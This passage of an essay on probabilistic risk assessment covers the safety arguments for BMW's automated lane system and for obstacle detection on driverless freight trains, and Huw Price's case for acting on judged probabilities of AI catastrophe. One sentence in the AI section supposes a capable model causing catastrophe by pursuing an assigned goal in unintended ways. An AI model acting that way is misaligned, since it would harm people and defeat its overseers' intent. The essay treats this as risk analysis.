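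The engineers then list situations that could cause harm and give each one a share of the allowed risk. One such situation is a vehicle that has stopped partly in the car's lane. Data from customers' cars suggest that this happens once in 50 hours of operation, and accident statistics suggest that one in ten collisions would be fatal if the car didn't react. If the engineers allow one fatal accident per billion hours from this cause, the car can fail to react at most once in 2 million encounters. The engineers can't stage 2 million encounters on a test track, so they divide the system into parts, test each part and calculate how errors combine.

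Some of the inputs are expert judgements, such as which errors could matter and which the calculation can leave out. Records contain one case of a tree falling across a German motorway in ten years. The analysts cautiously assume one every five years and conclude that the car needs no special defence against falling trees. Werling and colleagues admit that they know of no method sure to find every dangerous situation. The calculation also leaves out programming mistakes, which the engineers handle with ISO 26262's methods.

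In the example of the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters gave about 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours. The rate for this one situation was more than seven times the limit for all situations together. The simulations showed that the car's speed was the main cause, so the engineers limited how much faster it could go than the traffic in the next lane. As Apostolakis argued for reactors, an analysis can improve a design even if its final number is uncertain.

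Werling and colleagues don't say which calculations the approval authority examined, or whether it accepted any of the judged figures. The system also had to satisfy a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which requires the manufacturer to monitor the cars in use. The authority may have relied mainly on the regulation's requirements. BMW's case therefore shows that an applicant can use judged probabilities and gain approval, but not that an authority accepted them as proof.

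BMW has since dropped the system. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would remove it with the revised 7 Series in April 2026, because it was expensive and worked in few situations. Carscoops confirmed that the revised car lacks it and also mentioned regulation and liability as likely reasons. Neither outlet attributed the decision to a failure of the safety argument.

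### Three sensors and one assumption

Werling and colleagues use an example to show how dividing a system into parts reduces the testing needed. A car has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two.

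They estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2). This is the average that Bayes' rule gives after starting from a flat prior, and it comes to 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

The last term is there because the first three count a miss by all three sensors three times, and it should count only once.

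Testing the whole system would take about 91,000 stops without a failure to get the same estimate, which Werling and colleagues round to 100,000. Testing the sensors separately therefore cuts the testing needed by a factor of about 100. Both figures are averages. For a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.1 in 100,000, the whole system would need about 270,000 stops without a failure.

The choice of prior makes little difference here, since Jeffreys' prior would only roughly halve the result. The assumption that the sensors fail independently matters far more. It would be wrong if at least two sensors failed together in a few encounters, perhaps because heavy spray hid the pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar.

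| Encounters that defeat at least two sensors at once | Failures per 100,000 encounters | Chance that 1,000 test encounters include none of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.1 | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 101 | 37% |

A shared weakness that makes the system ten times as likely to fail would therefore probably not appear in the test. The totals of 0, 1 and 2 misses don't rule out a joint failure, because the second sensor's only miss may have involved the same pedestrian as one of the third's. If so, the whole system failed once in 1,000 encounters, and applying the same formula to it gives 2/1,002, about 180 times the calculated figure. If the records show no joint failure, 1,000 encounters on their own support an upper bound no lower than 3 in 1,000.

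Werling and colleagues assume independence in a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles and the engineers train their networks on separate data. But rain reduces both detection distance and road grip, so they say the simulation has to vary the two together. If engineers know a common cause of failures, they can estimate the failure probabilities separately with and without it. For unknown causes they can use a general model of dependent failures, but Werling and colleagues concede that rare failures provide too little data to set its values easily. An assessor who accepts the figure of 1.1 in 100,000 therefore accepts a judgement that the sensors share almost no weaknesses.

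Road testing of the whole car needs no such judgement, since a joint failure counts as a failure whatever its cause. A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, funded by the car supplier Continental, reviewed proposals for reducing the amount of road testing (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). They asked whether each proposal's effect could be calculated, what might invalidate it, which steps were missing from its argument, and whether it worked without knowing how the system works internally. Several proposals looked promising, but all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace road testing.

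Betschinske and colleagues also quote a draft standard under which about as much road testing "seems appropriate" for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. Deriving the amount for Level 3 from the acceptable risk, as engineers do for Level 2, would require more testing than is feasible. The draft instead sets the amount by judgement, once for the whole industry.

### Driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) relies even more heavily on independence. It considers driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 kilometres an hour on ordinary lines. It allows at most one missed obstacle per ten million hours, a less strict limit than for passenger trains because a collision would endanger fewer people.

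Their system has three modules, each with two detectors, one using a neural network and the other using conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either detector sees one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. The system therefore misses an obstacle only if all six detectors miss it.

Suppose each detector misses 4 per cent of obstacles. One module then misses 0.04², or 16 in 10,000. If the train meets an obstacle or poor visibility twice a day, a single module fails about once in 7,500 hours, far too often. (The paper gives a rate about half as high, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) With three independent modules, the rate is:

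2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 in ten billion per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit, although each detector on its own misses one obstacle in 25. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone could make such trains safe enough.

But if one obstacle in 10,000 is invisible to all six detectors, perhaps a grey object on grey ballast at dusk, the rate rises to about 83 times the limit. To stay within the limit, no more than about one obstacle in 830,000 can be invisible to all six. Showing this directly with 95 per cent confidence would require testing about 2.5 million representative obstacles without all six detectors missing the same one.

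Gleirscher and colleagues propose testing whether the two detectors in a module are independent. For each test image, they would record which pixels each detector relied on and check statistically whether the two sets are related. If they are, the engineers would retrain or redesign the network. Like the experiment with separately written programs, this test could expose a fairly common shared weakness but can't rule out a rare one. It also doesn't compare the three modules with each other.

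The approval rules would also have to change. The European railway standard for signalling electronics lets applicants count duplicated parts as protection only against random hardware faults. Gleirscher and colleagues use duplication to protect against a trained network's errors, so they conclude that their system can't be certified under current railway standards alone. They suggest using UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that takes such errors into account. Braband and Schäbe had pointed out that a draft of UL 4600 covers what to argue in a safety case, but not how to argue it.

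### Catastrophes without a record

A pedestrian detector has one task, and testers can count its misses. A general-purpose AI model can answer questions, write programs or operate other software, and its users keep finding new tasks for it. Some researchers fear that very capable models could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, for example by pursuing an assigned goal in a way that nobody intended. There is no record of such events from which to estimate how often they happen.

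A record of harmless use doesn't help much either. If a model has handled a billion requests without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe is 3 in a billion per request. At a billion requests a day, this would still allow three catastrophes a day. The bound also assumes that future requests resemble past ones and that the model stays the same. But developers replace models often, and an attacker would look for requests nobody has tried.

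The philosopher Huw Price nevertheless argues that judged probabilities should influence what people do about AI. In 2023 the journal *Nature* called on people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), he replies that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He sees no reason to choose between present and future risks. Price came to the debate with a position, having directed a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival.

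For comparison, he takes commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. He calls the resulting rate, roughly one accident per 10 million flights, a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. It is crude partly because nothing in AI clearly corresponds to a flight, so the figure could apply to each new model, to each year or to the technology as a whole. The outcomes also differ in size. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths, while the same chance of losing an airliner with 200 people on board means 0.00002.

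Such a low threshold makes precise estimates less important. Suppose that independent checks on the most capable models cost £1 billion a year and cut the yearly chance of human extinction by a tenth. If each prevented death is worth £2 million, as in the example of the plant barrier, the checks are worthwhile when that chance is above about 1 in 1.6 million. People who put it at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 100,000 can then agree on the checks, just as three different estimates all led the train operator to buy its backup. (The cost and the effect of the checks are assumptions, and the effect would be as hard to estimate as the risk.)

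A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion would not pay for the checks. But if she allows a 1 per cent chance that the people who say 1 in 100 are right, her overall probability is about 1 in 10,000. To get it below 1 in 10 million, she would have to be about 99.999 per cent sure that they are wrong. Price asks whether those who dismiss the danger have realistically estimated their own chance of error. He thinks they carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly investigating one.

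Critics can object that policy shouldn't depend on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because no objective, evidence-based ones exist. Price answers that AI differs from other risks in degree. The engineers who warned about the Space Shuttle's seals had no large statistical trials either, and decision makers often have to work with rough, disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a convincing case for investigating the risk, but much weaker support for any particular number. The Shuttle engineers at least had damaged seals and a long record of rocket flights as evidence. The knowledge behind an estimate of extinction from AI is weak by Flage and colleagues' grading, since there are no reliable data and experts disagree.

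A second objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything, because someone can always imagine a disaster bad enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Price finds this objection reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, where some leading researchers give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. This reply depends on the judgements that critics distrust. Leading researchers also disagree, and none of them has had the feedback that Strigini considers necessary for learning to judge rare events.

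Price's principle concerns when to take a danger seriously. To get a model approved, however, the developer would have to convince an authority that the risk is below the limit. An assessor with the sceptic's 1 per cent of doubt can't accept a claimed risk of 1 in 10 million, and no test described so far would remove that doubt. Rough beliefs can therefore justify an investigation, but they are not nearly good enough to justify approval on a numerical limit.

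The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in freezing weather, and their managers at first agreed. After NASA officials objected, the managers overruled the engineers. The engineers had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the burden should have been on others to prove that it was safe. Price notes that NASA and Thiokol at least had people whose job was to weigh such a warning. In 2023 he saw no institution with that responsibility for AI, and wanted scientific journals and academies to share the responsibility until such an institution existed.
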